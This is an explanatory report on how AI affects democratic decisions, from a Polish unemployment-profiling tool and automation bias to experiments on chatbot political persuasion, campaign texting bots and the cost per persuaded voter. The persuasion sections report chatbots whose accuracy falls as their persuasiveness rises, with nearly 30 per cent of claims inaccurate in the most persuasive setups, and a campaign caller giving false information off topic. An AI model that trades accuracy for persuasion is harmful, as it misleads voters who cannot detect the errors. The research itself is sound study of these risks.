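# AI influence on public opinion and government: democratic decision-making and human autonomy

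## Where can AI affect a democratic decision?

In a representative democracy, citizens exercise political power mostly through other people. They elect a parliament, the parliament passes laws and keeps a government in office or removes it, and ministries and local offices apply the laws to particular cases. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does tasks that used to need a person, such as writing, sorting and predicting, now plays some part in most of these steps. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook on the subject, that AI already selects the news people read, helps governments allocate resources and informs the decisions of courts and bureaucracies.

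A chatbot that argues with a voter about taxes has little in common with a program that scores a benefit claim, and the two raise different worries. The differences are easiest to see by following a single policy from start to finish.

### One policy, from opinion to case file

In 2014 Poland changed how its job centres help unemployed people. Citizens' opinions about who deserves help, how much, and on what conditions influence any such reform. People form these opinions from experience, family and news, and now also from chatbots and feeds ordered by algorithms. AI can therefore change what people believe. It can also distort what they appear to believe, since a program can write thousands of letters or posts that pass for the work of ordinary citizens (synthetic participation).

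In an election, parties turn opinions into programmes and compete for votes. AI can write their messages or imitate their opponents, as in the automated phone call that faked President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. It can also affect election administration. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes EagleAI, a tool that activists in the United States use to challenge voter registrations in bulk, often on thin evidence. At least one county in Georgia approved it for maintaining the voter roll.

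Parliament then votes on the bill. The Polish statute of March 2014 sorted the unemployed into three groups, called profiles, each entitled to different help. It required that the help suit each person's needs but did not specify how to determine those needs. Today, a member of parliament might ask a chatbot to summarise such a bill or draft an amendment. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law written entirely by an AI system.

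The ministry filled the gap in the Polish statute with a regulation listing fifteen factors to consider and a 24-item questionnaire scored by a points formula. The formula contained choices that parliament and the public never saw. Officials tuned it to place about 60 per cent of the unemployed in the middle profile, which had access to most of the help, and to split the rest evenly between the other two. That was a decision about who gets scarce money, although it looked like a technical setting. Most of the design work was finished before parliament voted, so the software shaped the law to a fair extent.

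Finally, AI can affect decisions about individuals. In Polish job centres, a clerk interviewed the claimant and entered the answers into a tool, which produced a profile that the clerk accepted or refused. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that around 30 per cent of claimants were placed in the third profile, for which job centres in practice had little to offer. In 2018 Poland's constitutional court ruled that parliament itself should have fixed in law which data the tool could use, and the government decided to scrap the system.

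The Polish tool simply added up points and used no machine learning, so it hardly counts as AI. But newer and far more capable systems are now used at the same point in the process.

### The chain of delegation

A chain of delegation connects voters to civil servants. Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analysed parliamentary government using agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003) identified four links in this chain in 17 West European democracies: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, with civil servants answering to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters.

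Agents are useful because they know things and have time that the principal lacks, and for the same reason they can get away with a lot. Agency theory divides the trouble in two. The principal may pick an unsuitable agent because it cannot see beforehand what the agent is like (adverse selection), or a suitable-looking agent may do something else once nobody is watching (moral hazard). Against these a principal has four means of control:

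- choosing the agent, as voters and party selection committees do;
- instructing it, through statutes, regulations and orders;
- monitoring it, through reports, questions, hearings and audits;
- removing it, by an election, a vote of no confidence or a dismissal.

Strøm judges that parliamentary systems are better at choosing people for office than at monitoring them afterwards. They may suit problems of adverse selection, but he calls them a less certain cure for moral hazard and lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among their weaknesses. Colleagues can typically assess a minister for years before she takes office. Governments buy software or build it in-house without that screening, so control over it depends more on monitoring and removal, where parliamentary systems are already weak.

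Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, extend the theory to this case and treat the AI system as an agent without intentions. Whereas a human agent may shirk, an AI system can depart from the principal's aims because of biased training data or a badly specified goal, and the principal has much the same difficulty noticing. They see three difficulties. Officials may be unable to understand how the system reaches its results (assessability), an office that has let its experienced staff go may be unable to take the task back (dependency), and people may have no clear way to challenge a result (contestability). The standard theory also assumes that the principal dictates the terms, but governments often buy a standard product and accept the vendor's terms.

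A points formula can be easier to understand than a clerk's decision, because people can read its rules line by line. In Poland, the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and obtained them. Legal action can remedy this kind of secrecy, but it helps less with a large machine-learning model, because even full access to the model may not show why it produced a particular result.

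Wuttke and colleagues also tested public reactions by giving respondents in the United Kingdom different short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. When a description highlighted one of the three difficulties, trust and the sense of control both fell sharply. The experiment measured feelings about control in response to a written scenario, so it provides little evidence of how much control officials really have.

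### Influence, help and transfer

At any stage of a democratic decision, AI can influence what people believe, help someone decide, or decide in their place.

AI can influence what people believe while leaving the decision to them. A voter who becomes more hostile to unemployment benefit after talking with a chatbot still casts her own vote. This is a form of epistemic influence, a broader term that also covers effects on how people judge evidence and whom they trust. Not all epistemic influence is bad (teachers and newspapers have it too), and philosophers disagree about when it becomes manipulation.

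When AI helps with a decision, a person with the authority to decide draws on its output. *Better Together?* (2025) evaluated an algorithm in a child protection service by randomly giving workers its support in some cases and not others. With the support, hospitalisations of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent and the most extreme cases of harm fell by two thirds. The paper attributes this to the algorithm helping workers make sense of additional information about families. The study covers only one service and one tool, but it was a field experiment that ran over several years, and it is a reason to hesitate before treating every algorithm in a government office as a loss of human judgment.

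In a transfer, the AI's output decides the matter unless a person intervenes. The obvious examples are administrative, such as a system that refuses a claim and sends the letter. But citizens can also hand over their part. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a working platform where an AI agent interviews a user about her views and then takes part in group deliberation while she is away. She can inspect and correct the result at any time, but if she doesn't look, the agent's contribution counts as hers.

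### How help turns into transfer

Decisions can shift from officials to an AI tool without any change in the law and without anyone intending it. Suppose an office buys a tool that recommends a category for each claimant. At first the clerks read the file, form a view and then check the recommendation. The work goes faster, so managers give each clerk more cases. The clerks start to look at the recommendation first and open the file only when something seems odd. After a few years, most of the staff have never sorted claimants unaided, though the clerks are still the legal decision-makers and still formally approve each category.

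Something like this seems to have happened in parts of Poland. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks overrode the computer in just under 1 in 100 cases in early statistics, and in below 4 in 100 in a later figure. They lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to write a justification only when they disagreed with the computer, so agreeing took less work.

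A low override rate does not by itself prove that clerks are approving a tool's results without scrutiny. If the tool is right 97 times in 100, a careful clerk will also overrule it only about 3 times in 100. Telling careful clerks from careless ones requires checking whether they caught the tool's mistakes. Some Polish clerks also adjusted the answers they entered to steer the result, a form of control that a count of overrides would miss. Although the software and the law were the same everywhere, in many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others its profile was one part of a wider assessment.

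Officials may defer to an AI system because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that they may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. It quotes a description of reviewers "not having the time, context or skills to make an adequate decision", which is more a staffing problem than a personal failing. Even officials who do stop to think may not be thinking independently. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape a person's judgment by shifting their attention and confidence, without changing who is formally responsible.

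The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop an automated decision. Legal protections tend to depend on whether such a person exists. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act applies its safeguards to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an official's formal presence may be enough to avoid them even where the machine in effect decides. One design it discusses sends a person only the cases where the model is uncertain, to judge unaided. Cases where the model is confident may then get only cursory approval, even though the model can be wrong about them. Public registers of government algorithms have the same weakness. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a benefits tool, and calls its statement that the tool only supports caseworkers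 "a comforting but shaky reassurance".

### What different theories ask of democracy

Whether any of this harms democracy depends on what people want democracy to do. Some theorists, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, care most about a fair contest in which leaders compete for votes and the losers leave office. Others want citizens to have equal influence, with no extra weight for those who have more money or are better organised. A third group, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, wants public reasoning, in which those in power justify their decisions with arguments that citizens can hear and answer.

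The theories can lead to different judgments of the same AI system. A party's chatbot might win over many voters in private conversations, using only true claims. The contest looks fair if rival parties can run their own chatbots, but someone who cares about equal influence will ask who could afford the best one. From the standpoint of public reasoning, the privacy of these conversations is a problem because opponents and journalists cannot rebut arguments they never hear.

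One proposal is to skip the vote and have AI infer what the public wants from everything people write. This might pick up shades of opinion that a ballot misses. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that voters determine for themselves how their preferences count, with one vote each, while an AI system assigns the weights by a process that hardly anyone can interpret. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because it concerns equality and consent. A related, older dispute is whether better decisions could ever justify rule by algorithm.

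### Language models and how researchers test them

Much of the software that scores claims is a formula or a statistical model fitted to past cases. The systems that talk to voters are chatbots, which are large language models used for conversation. These models learn from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. With this training alone, a model can continue any text in almost any voice, including a socialist's or a libertarian's. Developers therefore add post-training, which shapes how the model answers. They may show it examples of good replies, or have people rate its replies and then adjust the model to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. During post-training, a company largely decides whether its chatbot takes sides on a political question, sets out both positions or declines to answer. Summerfield and colleagues note that developers cannot avoid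 this choice.

A randomised experiment can test whether a chatbot changes people's minds. Simply comparing people who use it with people who don't is unreliable, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for an experiment. A computer randomly assigns 500 of them to discuss a benefit reform with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other 500, the control group, to chat about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for the reform from 0 to 100. If the average is 54 in the first group and 50 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 4 points.

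Chance can also produce a gap between two groups, so researchers report a margin of error. If answers vary widely, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 points, the margin here is about 3.7 points either way. The true effect could then plausibly be between almost nothing and nearly 8 points. With ten times as many people, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points.

An average effect of 4 scale points could mean that everyone moved by 4 points or that one person in ten moved by 40, so it does not show that 4 per cent of people changed their minds. It also does not translate directly into votes, because someone can move a long way, from 20 to 30, and still oppose the reform.

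## How strongly can a chatbot change political opinions?

A single conversation with a chatbot can shift people's agreement with a policy by roughly 9 to 13 scale points on average, measured immediately afterwards. Opinions of well-known candidates shift less, and most of the change fades within months. The evidence comes mainly from four large studies published in 2025 and 2026. Overlapping teams from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran three of them.

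*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models that had been told to argue for a particular side. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

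The average effect across the versions tested was 9.4 points. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with the larger GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two US studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

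### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Many people expected larger models to be more persuasive, which would favour whoever can afford the biggest. Commercial models are hard to compare on size alone because their post-training also differs, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave openly available models of very different sizes the same training for conversation. Among these models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion. Size had no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways.

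Post-training mattered more than computing power. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart and thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The trend across all models predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and this is a rough guide at best because it extends the trend far beyond any model in the study.

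The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds made no detectable difference. Using data about past conversations to favour the more promising replies added 2.3 points to the open models, but only 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models. This second method raised one small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. That result suggests that a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards.

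Instructions had an effect of similar size. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, the simplest of which was "Be as persuasive as you can". That instruction had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the simple instruction, including appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader encourages people to talk about their own experience.

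Personalisation added the least, 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. In some conversations the model had the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and party. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader. The result counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data. But any chatbot already adapts to what people tell it during the conversation, so the experiment measured only how much extra data adds to that.

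The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

### Opinions about candidates

Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than the 707 policy statements, because few people have a settled view on most of those statements. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or one that argued for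 Donald Trump, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

The American conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and by more among people who had opposed that candidate. In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare this with a realistic estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The effect reached double digits in another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, presumably because voters had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

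Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The results for this question are percentages of participants, not points on a scale.

| Country | Chatbot argued for | Extra share choosing that candidate, compared with people who met the rival chatbot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
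| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Each figure compares two groups that the chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of a single chatbot. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, support for Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher after the conversation than before. Support for Trump rose 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

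The American chatbots also raised existing supporters' stated likelihood of voting for their candidate by around 2.5 points. Most supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100 per cent, so the change came largely from the minority who hadn't. The results for turnout in Canada and Poland were less consistent.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Until 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference overall. But the results varied widely between studies, more than half of the comparisons involved a single written message, and several used models from the GPT-3 generation.

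*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google against much stronger human persuaders. Participants, again British Prolific users, discussed one of ten policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

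| Human persuaders | Preparation and rewards | Effect compared with control (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | No preparation, £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
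| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, in case the averages masked a few exceptional individuals. They found nobody who reliably beat the AI. The best individual, a debater, reached 9.9 points.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. They were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI in the same study before coaching, and 4.1 points less persuasive after it.

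Slowing the AI down had a much clearer effect. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In one version, the researchers delayed each AI reply by about 92 seconds and held it to about 55 words. The AI then had no measurable lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The slowed AI still wrote more in total, because it averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation and the debaters averaged 4.7. Word for word, then, the best human persuaders were at least as good as the AI, but they can't write as much in the same time.

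The set-up restricted the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, though a campaign worker could do both. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. A friend, a family doctor or a skilled speaker in the same room might do better.

### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human persuaders did about as well as the unrestricted AI.

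Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something each fell by nearly 12 points, while those for understanding and enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful questions than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones.

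The 2025 experiments had already produced similar evidence, with each additional claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the eight instructions tested, the instruction to use facts was the most effective and produced the most claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction, compared with fewer than 10 under others.

Claim density can also explain why coaching did so little. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's effect by about 4 points, or roughly 2.5 points for each doubling. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 54 per cent, which should add about 1.5 points at that rate. The measured gain of 1.0 is compatible with this, given its margin of error.

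But the number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. The 54 per cent rise was only 1.6 extra claims, so the coached debaters made four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed AI that made 12. Either they chose better claims or they persuaded people partly by other means. Slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages, so the experiment shows that output matters but does not isolate the effect of the claims.

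Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots to argue without facts or evidence. In Canada, this instruction cut the gain in Poilievre's vote share from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. It made no clear difference to Carney's gain or to vote choice in Poland. Facts seem to make chatbots much more persuasive in some contests, but chatbots can persuade without them.

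Nobody has yet established why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list is also more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the individual claims. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a persuader would then benefit from adding claims regardless of their quality.

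### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of what the chatbots told people in 2025 was true, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a language model with web search, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers'. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

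A plausible explanation is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of solid ones and adds doubtful ones. The false claims would then be a side effect of quantity, not the reason people changed their minds. Two results support this. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up also did not make it more persuasive, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

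The trade-off may not be permanent. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. All the models had the same instruction to provide information, so the difference probably comes from how companies build them. The errors can also favour one side. Vargiu and Nai note that in all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

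People were bad at detecting the errors. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones.

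This is not very surprising, because the false claims were mixed in with true ones on the same subject, and participants would have had to look each one up. Most people don't know the figures for asylum applications or rail subsidies by heart. The researchers add that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to think of objections. Whether persuading people this way wrongs them is a separate question, but audiences can't be relied on to punish a campaign for using false claims.

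### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion matters more in politics if people act on it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which chatbots asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had chatted about something neutral.

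Versions of the chatbot that changed opinions more did not reliably gather more signatures. The first experiment compared 15 versions and found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing. The second compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a version that could mix all the strategies.

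These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because the study compared only eight strategies. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 before researchers can tell it from chance. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they gained, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The petition study therefore shows that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is a poor way to predict which will get people to act, but it does not prove that opinion and action are unrelated.

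A good explanation for the mismatch is that the effect on opinions was mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the effect on signing was mainly among people who already did. Someone who has always disliked nuclear weapons has little room to become more opposed to them, but she may not have got round to signing a petition. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. For a campaign with many inactive supporters, mobilisation may be more useful.

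The 2026 study of expert persuaders also tested whether persuasion could increase donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving a pound or a signature is a small act and very different from voting, and none of these studies measured how people voted.

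### How long the effect lasts

Earlier studies followed participants for a month or two at most. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on Americans' support for candidates lasted that long.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone from the study of expert persuaders. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same statements again 5 to 10 months after their conversation (about 10 for most). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a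 detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

About a seventh of the AI's effect on opinions therefore remained. It is remarkable that a ten-minute typed conversation still had any effect after most of a year, but a campaign could not rely on 1.9 points from a conversation held the previous winter. It would have to hold the conversations close to the vote or repeat them, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, which leaves somewhat more room for chance findings.

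### Can the results be taken at face value?

Participants in an experiment sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. People who rate a policy before and after hearing the case for it can guess what the study is testing. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a study of chatbots and party hostility, cites evidence that results barely change even when researchers reveal the purpose of an experiment. The paper still treats effects measured right after a conversation as an upper limit on lasting change.

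Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, are unlikely to explain the AI's lead over humans. People who talked with a debater had the same reason to please the researchers as people who talked with the AI, but they changed their views less. It also seems unlikely that participants would still be trying to please the researchers ten months later. Demand effects are a bigger concern for the 13-point gap between the AI and control groups right after the conversation, and may explain some of it.

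In the published peer review of Lin and colleagues' paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that a person who goes from 100 to 98 on the scale has conceded very little, and asked how many people actually switched sides. The vote choice data partly answer this for the United States, where on balance about one or two people in every hundred moved to the chatbot's candidate. Switching was much more common on policies. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who opposed a policy before talking with the AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Some of these people would probably have crossed the middle of the scale anyway, so the difference between AI and humans is more informative than the 48 per cent itself.

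The most serious limitation is that participants were paid for their attention. Those on Prolific had signed up to do tasks for about £12 an hour, and in the 2026 policy experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. They chose to talk for longer than the minimum, so they weren't simply waiting for their money. But another referee pointed out that people who join a study and agree to chat about politics may be more open to argument than people who would never sign up. Outside a study, people can ignore the first message, and those who reply will also hear from the other side.

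## Can AI persuasion decide an election?

A campaign chatbot could decide an election, but only an extremely close one if voters answer it as rarely as Americans answered such chatbots in 2026. In a real campaign, unlike in the experiments, nearly everyone ignores the chatbot.

### From conversations to votes

The votes a candidate gains from a chatbot are roughly the product of four numbers:

people contacted × share who engage × change in vote choice × share of that change that lasts until polling day

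Whatever the opponent gains by the same means comes off the total.

In an example with invented numbers, a campaign texts 1,000,000 voters and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000 people, have a conversation with its chatbot. The conversations raise the candidate's support in this group by 5 percentage points, or 1,000 people. If 40 per cent of that change lasts, the candidate gains 400 votes. If 20 per cent of the voters talk to the chatbot instead and everything else stays the same, the gain is 4,000 votes.

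These inputs are fairly high estimates of the chatbot's influence. The American experiments before the 2024 presidential election found changes in vote choice smaller than 5 points, and 40 per cent is roughly the share of the effect on policy opinions that remained after one month.

George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes, and Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so 400 extra votes can change it by as much as 800. That could have reversed the result in Florida. In Georgia, even 4,000 extra votes would have changed the margin by at most 8,000, which was not enough to reverse the result. Margins in the hundreds are more common in small local races, but those also have far fewer voters to contact.

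If both campaigns run equally good chatbots and reach equally many persuadable voters, their gains should roughly cancel out. But in this example, a campaign with 20 per cent engagement would keep a 3,600-vote advantage over one with 2 per cent.

### Why reach matters more than persuasiveness

In the example, ten times the engagement brought ten times the votes. To get the same increase from better arguments, the chatbot would have to change vote choice by 50 points, which no campaign could achieve. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. An ordinary message with a very large audience will therefore usually have more effect than a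 very persuasive one with a typical audience.

In laboratory experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people with no preparation. That is a large advantage in a debate, but a campaign could lose all of it by choosing a channel that only a third as many voters respond to.

The argument is less reassuring about companies that already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so the companies that run them don't have to contact people first.

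### How campaigns used chatbots in 2026

*Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, 2023) describes an early trial in Pennsylvania, where an AI caller named Ashley phoned voters on behalf of the Democratic candidate Shamaine Daniels. In a test, Ashley answered questions about Daniels's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

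By 2026 vendors were selling a text-message version of the same idea. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives the vendor its website, speeches and press releases, and the chatbot is supposed to stick to that material. One firm, Vector Political, has a second bot check each answer before it goes out. A Republican strategist explains in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that a person usually still writes the first text and the AI takes over when the voter replies.

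Deseret News (2026) reports that a Democratic-aligned group, Defend Our Courts, hired one of these vendors, Convos, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that year. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, Convos's virtual assistant texted voters the group had identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Taylor won, but the result alone can't show whether the texts helped.

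In the midterm campaign, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7 per cent) had a conversation with his chatbot. Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. With the invented figures from above (5 points and 40 per cent), Parsi would gain 8 votes, and Vector's clients would gain 700 in total.

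Such figures are unaudited and come from the firms selling the product. Vector also told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, which suggests that most replies do not lead to what it counts as a conversation. Some people presumably reply only to ask the campaign to stop.

However, counting persuaded voters may miss much of what campaigns are paying for. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), so staff know whom to pursue and whom to leave alone. Parsi's team received every conversation in full and planned to follow up with human callers. Parsi himself phoned people the tool had marked as strongly opposed to him.

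Nobody knows how many campaigns used these tools. Convos worked for 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026. By July it had roughly half that many. Vendors say their clients prefer to keep quiet about using the tools, partly because they don't know how voters would react.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The paper's first survey experiment was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that colleges charge state residents. A chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. The researchers then measured how much it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot.

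| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column shows the cost of persuading one person, which takes 20 conversations because the lasting effect was 5 points. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all the money went towards getting people's attention.

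The figure for advertising depends on a guess about how much smaller a video's effect is in ordinary life than in a survey, where people have to watch it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest answer because effects in field experiments tend to be very small and experts tend to be overconfident. At 5 cents a view, that gives a cost of $100 per persuaded person.

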